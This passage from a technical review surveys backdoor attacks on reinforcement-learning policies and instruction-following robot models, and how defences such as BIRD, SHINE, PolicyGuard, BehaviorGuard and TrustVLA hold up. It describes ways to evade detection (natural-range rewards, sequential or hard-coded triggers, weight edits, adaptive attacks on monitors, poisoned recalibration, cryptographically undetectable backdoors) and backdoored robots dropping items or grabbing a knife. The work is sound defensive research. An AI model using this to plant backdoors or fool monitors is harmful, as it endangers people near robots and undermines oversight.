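Most published defences assume that the attack leaves a trace in the rewards, that its trigger fits into one observation, that the policy learned the backdoor in training, or that the attacker does not know the defence. Researchers have since built attacks that break each of these assumptions.

### Rewards that look normal

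Older attacks planted a backdoor by rewarding the target action far more than the environment ever would. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in the Atari game Q\*bert, where natural rewards lie between 0 and 1. Two older attacks, including the one by Kiourti and colleagues, produced rewards between −5 and +6. A customer who monitors training could catch both, with no false alarms, by flagging every reward outside the natural range. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which weakens these attacks even if nobody notices them.

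Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack, Q-Incept (Guo and Huang call it Q-Inception), that keeps every reward within the natural range. Policies backdoored this way chose the target action on 100% of triggered observations in five of seven environments. In Q\*bert, the two older attacks reached 23% and 56% under the same reward limit. Q-Incept was least successful in a highway-merging task, at 62%. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the task has only positive rewards, so the attacker cannot punish the policy for ignoring the trigger. Designers might be able to make policies harder to backdoor by using only positive rewards.

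The new attack is a particular problem for BIRD, which searches the value network for a patch that raises the predicted return. In a small example from Rathbun and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, the best action is worth 99 without the trigger and the target action is worth 100 with it. BIRD would have to find a patch that raises the prediction by about 1%, and its penalty on large patches works against such a small gain.

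A detector that examines only observations and actions does not depend on the rewards used in training. PolicyGuard detected Q-Incept almost as well as the older attack, with an AUROC of 0.843 versus 0.857 in Pong and 0.864 versus 0.869 in Breakout.

Yu and colleagues compared BehaviorGuard with BIRD and SHINE by measuring how much of the lost performance each defence restores:

$$M = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{triggered}}}{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{triggered}}}.$$

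Here $R_{\text{triggered}}$ is the score with the trigger and no defence, $R_{\text{defended}}$ is the score with the trigger and the defence, and $R_{\text{normal}}$ is the score without the trigger. An $M$ of 1 means full recovery. In Breakout, BehaviorGuard raised the score with the trigger from 33 to 518, compared with a normal score of 445, which gives an $M$ of 1.18.

| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
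|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Rewards kept within the normal range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Sequential trigger, single policy | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Sequential trigger, cooperating team | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

BehaviorGuard is the only one of the three that recovers at least 95% of the lost performance in every row. The figures are averages across environments, so a failure in a single game might not show up in them.

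SHINE's drop in the second row is hard to explain, because SHINE learns from lost games and limiting the rewards in training does not hide a loss in operation. The target action may have done less harm, which would leave weaker clues about the trigger in lost games. In Breakout, Rathbun and colleagues used standing still as the target action, and they note that a player can often do this for several steps without consequence.

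### Triggers spread over several steps

The sequential trigger for a single policy is the patch that appears in the four corners of the screen in order, and the backdoor activates only after the fourth step. A method that reconstructs one fixed patch can capture only part of this pattern, which may explain why BIRD and SHINE recover less.

BehaviorGuard has an easier task because it detects changes in the policy's actions. The policy still acts normally during the four trigger steps, so there is nothing to flag. Afterwards, BehaviorGuard can respond as it would to an instant trigger, with just as much time to intervene, because the harm begins only once the trigger is complete.

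Guo and Huang varied the length of an opponent's trigger moves from 5 to 20 steps and report that PolicyGuard's AUROC stayed above 0.85 in both You Shall Not Pass and the four-legged race. But their main results give an AUROC of only 0.766 for the race, and they do not explain the difference. It is therefore unclear how well PolicyGuard detects triggers of different lengths in the race.

### Backdoors planted after training

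*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that edits the weights of a trained policy. It needs no training data and only minutes of computing time. An attacker could download a popular policy, alter it and upload it again under a similar name. In the thesis, Vyas adds a backdoor caused by memory faults while the policy is running. The experiments simulate these faults in software.

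Vyas applied BIRD and SHINE to both kinds of backdoor and to the older attack by Kiourti and colleagues. The table shows average scores after the repair.

| Backdoor | Repair | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | BIRD | 20.0 | 275 | 548 |
| Learned in training | SHINE | 20.9 | 330 | 545 |
| Edited weights | BIRD | −19.9 | 17 | 214 |
| Edited weights | SHINE | −20.4 | 5 | 190 |
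| Simulated memory fault | BIRD | −19.3 | 19 | 263 |
| Simulated memory fault | SHINE | −20.7 | 35 | 142 |

Pong scores range from −21 to 21, so the policies with the newer backdoors still lost almost every point after the repair. The text of the thesis gives different figures for some results, such as 40 instead of 190 in Space Invaders, but both sets of figures show that the repairs failed.

The successes against the older attack are less convincing. According to Vyas's measurements, that attack lowered the Breakout score by only about 3% before any repair. The policy chose the target action 27% of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random among four actions. BIRD and SHINE therefore had almost nothing to restore in Breakout. Pong is a better test because the attack lowered the score there by 88%.

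Vyas argues that the repairs fail against memory faults because they depend on information from training. This explanation fits BIRD. If an attacker edits only the finished policy, the value network never learned from falsified rewards, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a high return when the trigger appears. The explanation fits SHINE less well, because SHINE learns from lost games and should be ideally suited to a small fixed patch that ruins the score. Comparing SHINE's reconstructed patch with the real one would show whether the search or the retraining failed.

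The memory-fault test even gave the repairs an unrealistic advantage. Vyas saved the corrupted policy and then tried to repair it. In a real attack, the fault would occur only after the repair.

A defender can guard against both attacks without recognising a backdoor by using a checksum, a short number computed from the policy's weights. A well-designed checksum changes if anyone alters the weights. Users can compare the checksum of a downloaded policy with one the original developer published, but this does not help if the developer is the attacker.

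Repeating the check during operation could also reveal memory faults. Vyas considers continuous monitoring too demanding for large or real-time systems, but many control networks are small. A network with 10,000 weights occupies 40 kilobytes at four bytes per weight. Even at 1 GB per second, a processor could read them all in 0.04 ms.

Vyas also suggests monitoring activations but did not test this against either attack. The existing activation detector might miss the backdoor made by editing weights, because it can work through a single neuron in each layer. The detector counts how many of 64 neurons leave their normal range, and about 2.6 do so on an ordinary step, so one more would be hard to notice. Measuring how far each neuron strays from its range might help, since this backdoor amplifies the signal it carries.

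Another attack in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* corrupts a software component used in training, so every policy trained with it acquires the backdoor. BIRD and SHINE both retrain the policy, and a user who retrained with the same component would plant the backdoor again. The paper concludes that the attack defeats every defence based on retraining, but it does not test this, and the conclusion holds only if the retraining uses the corrupted component. A defender should therefore retrain with software from an independent source.

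### Backdoors outside the network

An attacker can leave the policy network clean and put the backdoor in the program around it, which Guo and Huang call a hard-coded attack. The program checks each observation for the trigger and switches to a second, harmful policy when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC of several detectors against learned and hard-coded backdoors.

| Detector | Patch, learned | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, learned | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
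|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

For the hard-coded test, Guo and Huang replaced Neural Cleanse with a related method that does not need access to the network.

Four of the six detectors fell to chance level, including STRIP, which had been the best against learned patches. STRIP and SCALE-UP rely on altered copies of the observation. A network often still responds to an altered version of a trigger it has learned, but an exact rule in program code may not. PolicyCleanse learns from moves that partly succeed, and with an exact rule no move does. SHINE and PolicyGuard were unaffected, probably because they examine the behaviour that follows the trigger.

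The hard-coded attack also contradicts a central claim behind BehaviorGuard. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor must shift a policy's action probabilities even when no trigger is present. A hard-coded backdoor leaves normal behaviour unchanged, so BehaviorGuard's verdict on a trigger-free run would not detect it. Its flags for single steps could still work once the trigger appears.

Users who receive the weights can avoid this attack by loading them into their own program and discarding the supplier's code. This is not possible with a closed system that only accepts observations and returns actions.

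### Attackers who know the defence

Rathbun and colleagues tested Bharti and colleagues' filter against an attacker who can compute the same filter. The filter turns a triggered observation $s+f$ into $Ps+Pf$, and its guarantee requires $Pf$ to be zero. But in Q\*bert, the filter left a large, visible remnant of an ordinary patch, so a backdoor that responds to the remnant can survive.

Against an unadapted backdoor, the best filter setting reduced the attack's success rate to 18% and kept the score high. Against the adapted one, every setting left either a successful attack or a collapsed score. The filter had already failed against the missing tile, but this failure is worse because the trigger was a patch of the kind the filter was meant to remove. Keeping the filter secret would hardly help, because anyone who can record clean games can compute a similar one.

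Rathbun and colleagues also list BIRD among the defences whose weaknesses they have demonstrated, but their adaptive experiment covers only the filter.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against two adaptive strategies. In You Shall Not Pass and the two-legged race, the attacker chose triggered actions that PolicyGuard rated as no more unfamiliar than normal ones. The policy failed to learn the backdoor at both the usual poisoning rate of 20% and at 40%. Above 40%, the trigger began to work, but the policy won fewer games when the trigger was absent, and the actions looked clearly unusual again. Guo and Huang conclude that an attacker cannot combine a strong effect, good normal performance and stealth.

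The second strategy changes the trigger patch's appearance so that PolicyGuard scores it as familiar. In Breakout, this lowered the AUROC only from 0.869 to 0.837.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were narrow. They covered three games, and in each case the defender trained a new detector after the attacker had finished, so the attacker knew the method but not the detector in use. Guo and Huang suggest that the patch fitted the old detector too closely. An attacker who prepared for many versions of the detector might do better.

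The test in the contests also does not show how much protection the detector itself provides. At poisoning rates up to 40%, the attack failed because the policy did not learn the backdoor, so the detector had nothing to catch. A hard-coded backdoor would avoid this problem because it does not have to be learned. Guo and Huang tested hard-coded and adaptive attacks separately, and a combined test would be more informative than either.

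Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work. The earlier made-up policy with three actions shows why this matters. Its average probabilities for staying, going left and going right are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose that a trigger changes the probabilities to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38. The drift score is then

$$\tfrac12\left[(-1.2)^2 + 0.6^2 + 1.8^2\right] = 2.52.$$

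This is less than the 3.4 for the harmless step, where the policy was unusually sure about staying. But the paddle would still go right on every triggered step, because BehaviorGuard's algorithm takes the policy's most likely action. Any threshold low enough to catch the triggered steps would also flag the harmless one. How much room a real policy leaves for such an attack depends on how widely its normal probabilities vary.

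An attacker who knows the defence can also cause false alarms on purpose. In a contest, an opponent could behave strangely until the defence switches to its fallback, even if the policy has no backdoor. A predictable fallback, such as a fixed list of actions, could be easier to beat than the policy.

### When normal conditions change

A detector's threshold depends on the conditions in which the defender recorded clean behaviour. New opponents change the situations a policy faces, a worn sensor changes the observations it receives, and an update changes the policy's responses. Any of these changes can raise the detector's scores for harmless steps.

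Even a modest shift in harmless scores can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose that these scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at the 95th percentile, so 5% of harmless steps exceed it. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, about 26% do. If an alarm requires five flagged steps in a row, errors are independent and the policy makes 50 decisions a second, false alarms rise from one every 18 hours to about 210 an hour.

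Guo and Huang tested one such change by adding random noise to the observations. PolicyGuard remained effective up to a noise magnitude of 0.2 but became much less accurate beyond that. It may be more robust to a change of policy, because the detector was tested only on policies whose games were not used to train it. However, those policies all played the same games under the same rules.

If the defender tries to fix this by updating the record of normal behaviour during operation, the detector learns to treat any trigger that appears during that time as normal. In the three-action example, a typical trigger raised the probability of going right to 0.95, which by itself added 28 points to the drift score. If the defender recalibrates on live data in which 5% of steps contain this trigger, the average probability of going right rises from 0.20 to 0.24 and its standard deviation from 0.10 to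 0.19. The same triggered action then adds only 7 points.

An attacker can also raise the threshold if the defender keeps resetting it to the 95th percentile of the latest 10,000 scores. Slightly more than 500 triggered steps raise it to the level of the triggered scores, which takes about 10 seconds at 50 decisions a second. The attacker could instead spread those steps over the whole 200-second window to avoid five flags in a row.

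PolicyGuard has a similar weakness, because a triggered step that becomes a reference point could make later copies of itself look familiar. With a single reference point whose value is known exactly, the variance at that point is $1-1^2=0$.

It would be safer to recalibrate on new data only after someone has checked that the system behaved correctly while the data were recorded. The defender could also limit how far each update moves the threshold and keep the original detector running for comparison. These precautions slow recalibration, so the defence may need a more cautious fallback in the meantime.

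### Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that cryptography can hide a backdoor from testing before deployment. The paper describes classifiers with a trigger that works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It proves that, if nobody can forge the signatures, an examiner who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ.

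They also proved that access to all the weights does not help for some simple kinds of model, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. This second result does not cover the deep networks used in most control policies.

The first result matters for any method that searches for a trigger by experiment, such as PolicyCleanse or the offline search in *Plan2Cleanse*. These methods find moves that do some harm and then improve on them. They can't do this if a policy responds only to one exact sequence of 20 moves. With eight options for each move, there are $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible sequences, and a simulator that tried a million per second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that a policy is clean.

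A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explore this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). Their methods depend on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function $g$ of the input, then $g(x) = g(x+r) - g(r)$ for any $r$. The defender can choose $r$ at random, query the model at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first. Neither query is likely to contain the trigger, even if $x$ does.

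For example, a balancing robot's correct torque might be −2 times its tilt. A tilt reading of exactly 0.3 triggers the backdoor, and the policy outputs +5 instead of −0.6. The defender picks $r = 0.4$ and queries the policy at $0.3 + r = 0.7$ and at $r = 0.4$. The outputs are −1.4 and −0.8, and subtracting the second from the first gives the correct torque, −0.6.

This works for balancing near an upright position, where a linear rule is often a good approximation. It fails in Breakout because adding two screens does not produce a meaningful screen, and the correct action is not a linear function of the pixels.

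Neither line of work rules out a runtime monitor that watches behaviour. The proof of undetectability concerns inputs that an examiner without the key can find. Once the attacker shows the trigger, the policy's action changes, and the monitor can observe that action. But the proof does not guarantee that the monitor will recognise the action as wrong, which requires a separate standard of acceptable behaviour, such as a safety rule or a reliable record of what the policy normally does in the same situation.

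The attacker also has to deliver the trigger. A signature is a long, exact pattern, which is easy to insert into a data feed but much harder to show to a moving camera through dust, glare and changing distance.

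## Has any defence been shown to work on robots or other physical systems?

Dust, glare and changing distances can interfere with both triggers and detectors. Even so, researchers have tested most of the backdoor defences described so far only in games and simulators. The F-16 that recovered after its pilot lost consciousness shows that switching to an automatic backup can work on a real machine, but no backdoor was involved. The few backdoor defences tested on real robots date from 2026 and protect a newer kind of policy that follows written instructions. One of them restored much of a backdoored robot arm's performance.

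### What the test environments leave out

| Test environment | Backdoor defences tested there |
|---|---|
| Atari games | Bharti and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Guo and Huang; *Plan2Cleanse* |
| Grid worlds | Vyas and colleagues; the TrojAI detectors |
| Simulated wrestlers and runners | *PolicyCleanse*; Chen and colleagues; Yuan and colleagues; Yu and colleagues; Guo and Huang; *Plan2Cleanse* |
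| Simulated teams | Chen and colleagues; Yu and colleagues |
| Simulated mobile network | *Plan2Cleanse* |
| Simulated robot driving | The TrojAI detectors |

A simulator normally waits for the next action, so a slow defence does no harm there, but a real robot keeps moving while the defence runs. Simulated observations are usually exact, whereas a real robot's camera may have a dirty lens, or its gripper may hide the object it is about to grasp. Real motors also respond with a delay, so an odd movement may result from an earlier command. Experimenters can restart the episode after a simulated fall, but they can't undo an injury caused by a real robot dropping a knife.

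In Guo and Huang's noise test, PolicyGuard's accuracy dropped when the noise magnitude exceeded 0.2, but it dropped less in Pong and Breakout than in the contests. Guo and Huang suspect that the network that encodes the game screens tolerates noise better than the one that encodes the simulated bodies' physical state. Many robot controllers also take joint positions and speeds as input, so the weaker result from the contests is probably more relevant to them. Guo and Huang acknowledge that they have not validated PolicyGuard's uncertainty score under real-world conditions.

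*Plan2Cleanse* uses a planner that depends on a simulator even after deployment. It argues that moderate simulator errors are acceptable because the planner only compares short simulated futures. For a robot that touches objects, a defender would need to check this on the robot itself, because a small error in an object's position can determine whether a grasp succeeds.

### How instruction-following robots choose actions

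A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, such as "pick up the carrot and place it in the pot". According to *AttackVLA* (2025), its three main parts are a network that processes the images, a large language model, and a component that represents actions in a form the language model can handle.

These models often output several actions at once, called a chunk. The model in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) outputs 50 actions per query and learned by imitating expert demonstrations. This training uses no rewards and produces no value network, so BIRD would have nothing to search.

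A query takes much longer than one step of a small control network. Simulations in *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) averaged 103 to 114 ms per query, or about nine queries a second. If a robot executes 50 actions a second, a chunk of 50 actions lasts one second.

When a policy outputs actions in chunks, a trigger that appears mid-chunk has no effect until the next query, because the policy receives no new image before then. A monitor that checks each query before the robot starts the resulting chunk can therefore stop even the first harmful action, and it may have far longer than 20 ms to do so. But if the monitor recognises the trigger one query late, the robot may already have executed a whole chunk of harmful actions.

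Other robots use a language model as a planner. The model writes a list of steps, such as walking to the kitchen and picking up a cup, and separate software turns each step into movements.

### Evidence that these robots can carry backdoors

*BadVLA* (2025) reports that a single visual trigger can disrupt a model's behaviour across several tasks and robots, while performance without the trigger stays normal. The attack only makes the robot fail, whereas later attacks control what the robot does.

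The DropVLA attack (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) targets a single action. According to *TMT*, it makes the gripper open when the instruction contains a certain word and a red dot appears in the image. This could injure someone if the robot is holding a knife. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that the trigger needs both the word and the dot, so a defence that examines only the image or only the text has less information to detect it with.

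An attack called GoBA redirects the robot towards another goal. *TMT* demonstrates this with a real arm that was instructed to put a carrot in a pot. When the trigger, an eggplant, was on the table, the arm picked up a knife instead.

Ordinary factory objects can also serve as triggers. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested backdoored policies on two real robots that sorted screws and packed parts. When the trigger was present, the robots dropped what they were carrying. The attack succeeded in up to 10 of 10 attempts, and normal performance also reached 10 of 10.

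Further training on clean data may not remove such a backdoor. Fu and colleagues tested an attack called INFUSE, which hides the backdoor in parts of the network that later training hardly changes. After clean training, one policy succeeded in 488 of 500 episodes without the trigger and in none of 500 with it.

In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) used the robot's own past actions as the trigger. In their simulation, a language model guided four-legged robots out of a room. The model chose each movement based on a summary of laser-scanner readings and a log of recent actions. The supplier had hidden a rule in the model's instructions that made the robot stop after three particular movements in a row. The attack succeeded in all ten trials for every combination of robot, language model and room except one, where a robot left the room before the trigger could appear.

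However, the experimenters wrote the three movements directly into the log. The tests therefore show that the language model follows the hidden rule, but not that an attacker could make a robot perform those movements at a chosen moment.

A filter on the robot's sensor readings would not catch this trigger, because the readings contain nothing unusual. A safety monitor that treats stopping as harmless would also miss the attack. PolicyGuard might detect a robot stopping in front of an open door, since it checks both the situation and earlier actions, but this has not been tested.

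### Checking a plan before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) checks a planner's list of steps for harm, whatever caused it. It first cuts the description of the home down to the objects the plan involves. A language model then judges the steps one at a time. After each accepted step, another call to a language model updates the description, for example to record that a cup now contains bleach. This helps because the step that serves coffee in that cup may come much later in the plan.

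To test the method, the researchers built a dataset from 750 ordinary household plans and 91 harmful behaviours. They compared the step-by-step check with a simpler one in which the language model judges the whole plan at once. The table shows the results for three of the six models tested. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Language model | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
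|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

These models did worse with the more elaborate check, mainly because they flagged harmless steps such as walking towards a bin. It helped the other three, which had found only 51% to 79% of harmful plans when they judged the whole plan at once. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones may do better. But in a home where harmful plans are rare, a larger share of alarms would be false than in this dataset.

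Altaweel and colleagues also had a real robot carry out one of the harmful plans, and it threw away a container of medicine. This shows the danger but does not test whether the check would have prevented the harm. They do not report how long a check takes.

Speed matters less here than in motor control, because the robot can stand still until the check finishes. If each call to a language model took one second, two calls for each of ten steps would take 20 seconds, which is a tolerable wait before a robot makes coffee. At 50 decisions a second, a check on every motor command would have to finish within 20 ms, so even one such call would be 50 times too slow.

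However, the check uses only what is known before the robot starts, so it can't account for a child who walks into the kitchen afterwards. The component that moves the arm may also have its own backdoor, which a check of the plan would miss. For example, "Put the carrot in the pot" is a harmless plan, but the arm with the GoBA backdoor picked up a knife.

### Detecting a trigger while the robot works

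The defence by Fu and colleagues, called TrustVLA, looks for a trigger's effects inside the network. The network divides each image into 256 patches. For each patch, TrustVLA computes an uncertainty

$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V},$$

where $V$ is the number of entries in the language model's vocabulary and $E$ is the total evidence that the network assigns to them. Uncertainty normally varies from patch to patch, but in the two attacks they studied, a trigger made it almost uniform. TrustVLA combines this sign with two others into a score $R(X)$ for the image $X$. The score counts as suspicious if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which the defender sets using trigger-free runs.

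TrustVLA then hides groups of up to 16 patches and recalculates the score for each group. A group $G$ counts as the trigger only if $R(M_G(X)) \le \tau$, where $M_G(X)$ is the image with $G$ hidden. The defence fills in the trigger region to match its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the policy. If no group qualifies, the robot stops.

In simulation, TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered episodes and raised no false alarms in 4,000 normal ones. When the trigger was present, the backdoored policies failed every time without the defence and succeeded in 84% to 98% of episodes with it, depending on the task set and the attack. Compressing the image or adding noise to it did not help.

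TrustVLA's monitoring took 6 to 21 ms per query in normal episodes. In triggered episodes, the defence took 16 to 50 ms per query on average, because it searched for the trigger in 3% to 8% of queries. A single search takes much longer than these averages. In one set of tasks, the defence took 17.6 ms per query in normal episodes and 49.2 ms in triggered ones, with a search in 7.5% of queries. If monitoring takes the same time in both cases, each search took about $(49.2 - 17.6)/0.075 \approx 420$ ms. The same calculation for the other sets gives 340 to 415 ms. During a search, the robot would have to wait or continue with old commands.

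The detector in *TMT* also works inside the network, but it should recognise triggers even in tasks missing from its training data. It computes two scores. The first measures how much the network's representation of the image and instruction differs from normal ones. The second measures whether the representation changes as expected from one layer to the next. If $H_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, the change is

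$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ adjusts for the typical size of changes at that layer. A small network learns to predict $\Delta_\ell$ from trigger-free runs, and a large prediction error raises an alarm.

The paper compares both detectors in simulated tasks they were not trained on. The delay is the average number of queries between the trigger and the alarm.

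| Attack | *TMT*: detected | False alarms | Delay | TrustVLA: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 0.6% | 0 | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.28 | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With no delay, a robot that waits for the check could reject the first harmful chunk of actions. Against DropVLA, the gripper may have opened long before the alarm. At 50 actions a second, a delay of 5.68 queries lasts about 1.1 seconds with chunks of 10 actions and 5.7 seconds with chunks of 50.

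The results in *TMT* also depend on the detector having already identified a triggered run in a familiar task, which it needs in order to select the one layer used by the second score. Without that score, the detector caught only 0.6% of the GoBA runs and 15.2% of the DropVLA runs in unfamiliar tasks. A robot that meets its first trigger in a new task would therefore have little protection.

### Tests on physical robots

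*TMT* describes a test on a real WidowX robot arm with the GoBA attack. The detector learned from trigger-free runs of two tasks and then monitored two other tasks. It detected every triggered run and raised no false alarms. However, the percentages reported for competing detectors are consistent with a total of only 60 harmless runs. With that few runs, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

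This test was probably fairly easy. A general method for spotting unusual data, which used only the robot's state, also achieved a perfect result, although it had detected just 0.6% of the GoBA runs in simulation. The test covered only detection, with no delay reported and no attempt to correct the robot's actions. It left out STRIP and a similar method because running the policy repeatedly on altered images took longer than the robot's time limit for a query, which shows that speed matters on a real robot.

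No published study appears to have measured detection rate, false alarms, delay and successful intervention together on a physical robot. Fu and colleagues came closest. They put a BadVLA backdoor into the policy of a six-jointed arm with two cameras and used a purple wooden block as the trigger. The arm had to put toy strawberries in a bowl or stack blocks on a plate. The table shows how many runs out of 30 succeeded.

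| Condition | Strawberries | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean policy | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored policy, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored policy, trigger, TrustVLA | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA brought the arm almost back to the backdoored policy's normal performance. This is good evidence that a defence can repair a camera image well enough for a real robot to keep working. However, with only 30 runs, the true success rate on the strawberry task could be anywhere from about 33% to 67%. The comparison also includes no runs with the defence on and the trigger absent, so it gives no false-alarm rate for the arm. The detection rates and computing times come from simulation.

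Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, use a similar approach in a defence called Bera. It looks for image patches whose representation $b$ lies unusually far from the normal average $\mu$, as measured by

$$(b-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (b-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how normal patches vary. If such a patch also attracts an unusual amount of the network's attention, Bera removes it and reconstructs that part of the image. Li and colleagues tried Bera on a two-armed desktop robot and on humanoid robots, and report that it reliably removed triggers and restored safe behaviour. One design choice is hard to justify. Bera sorts patches into six groups by attention because the robot's arm has six joints, but the number of joints has no obvious connection to where a trigger appears in an image.

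Both methods repair part of an image. Fu and colleagues do not expect TrustVLA to recover from triggers that alter the whole image or are part of an object the task requires, and they make no claim about triggers in the written instruction. Their purple block was a small, separate object that TrustVLA could erase. The eggplant in *TMT*'s WidowX test was also a separate object, but TrustVLA detected none of the GoBA runs and raised false alarms in 8% of the harmless runs.
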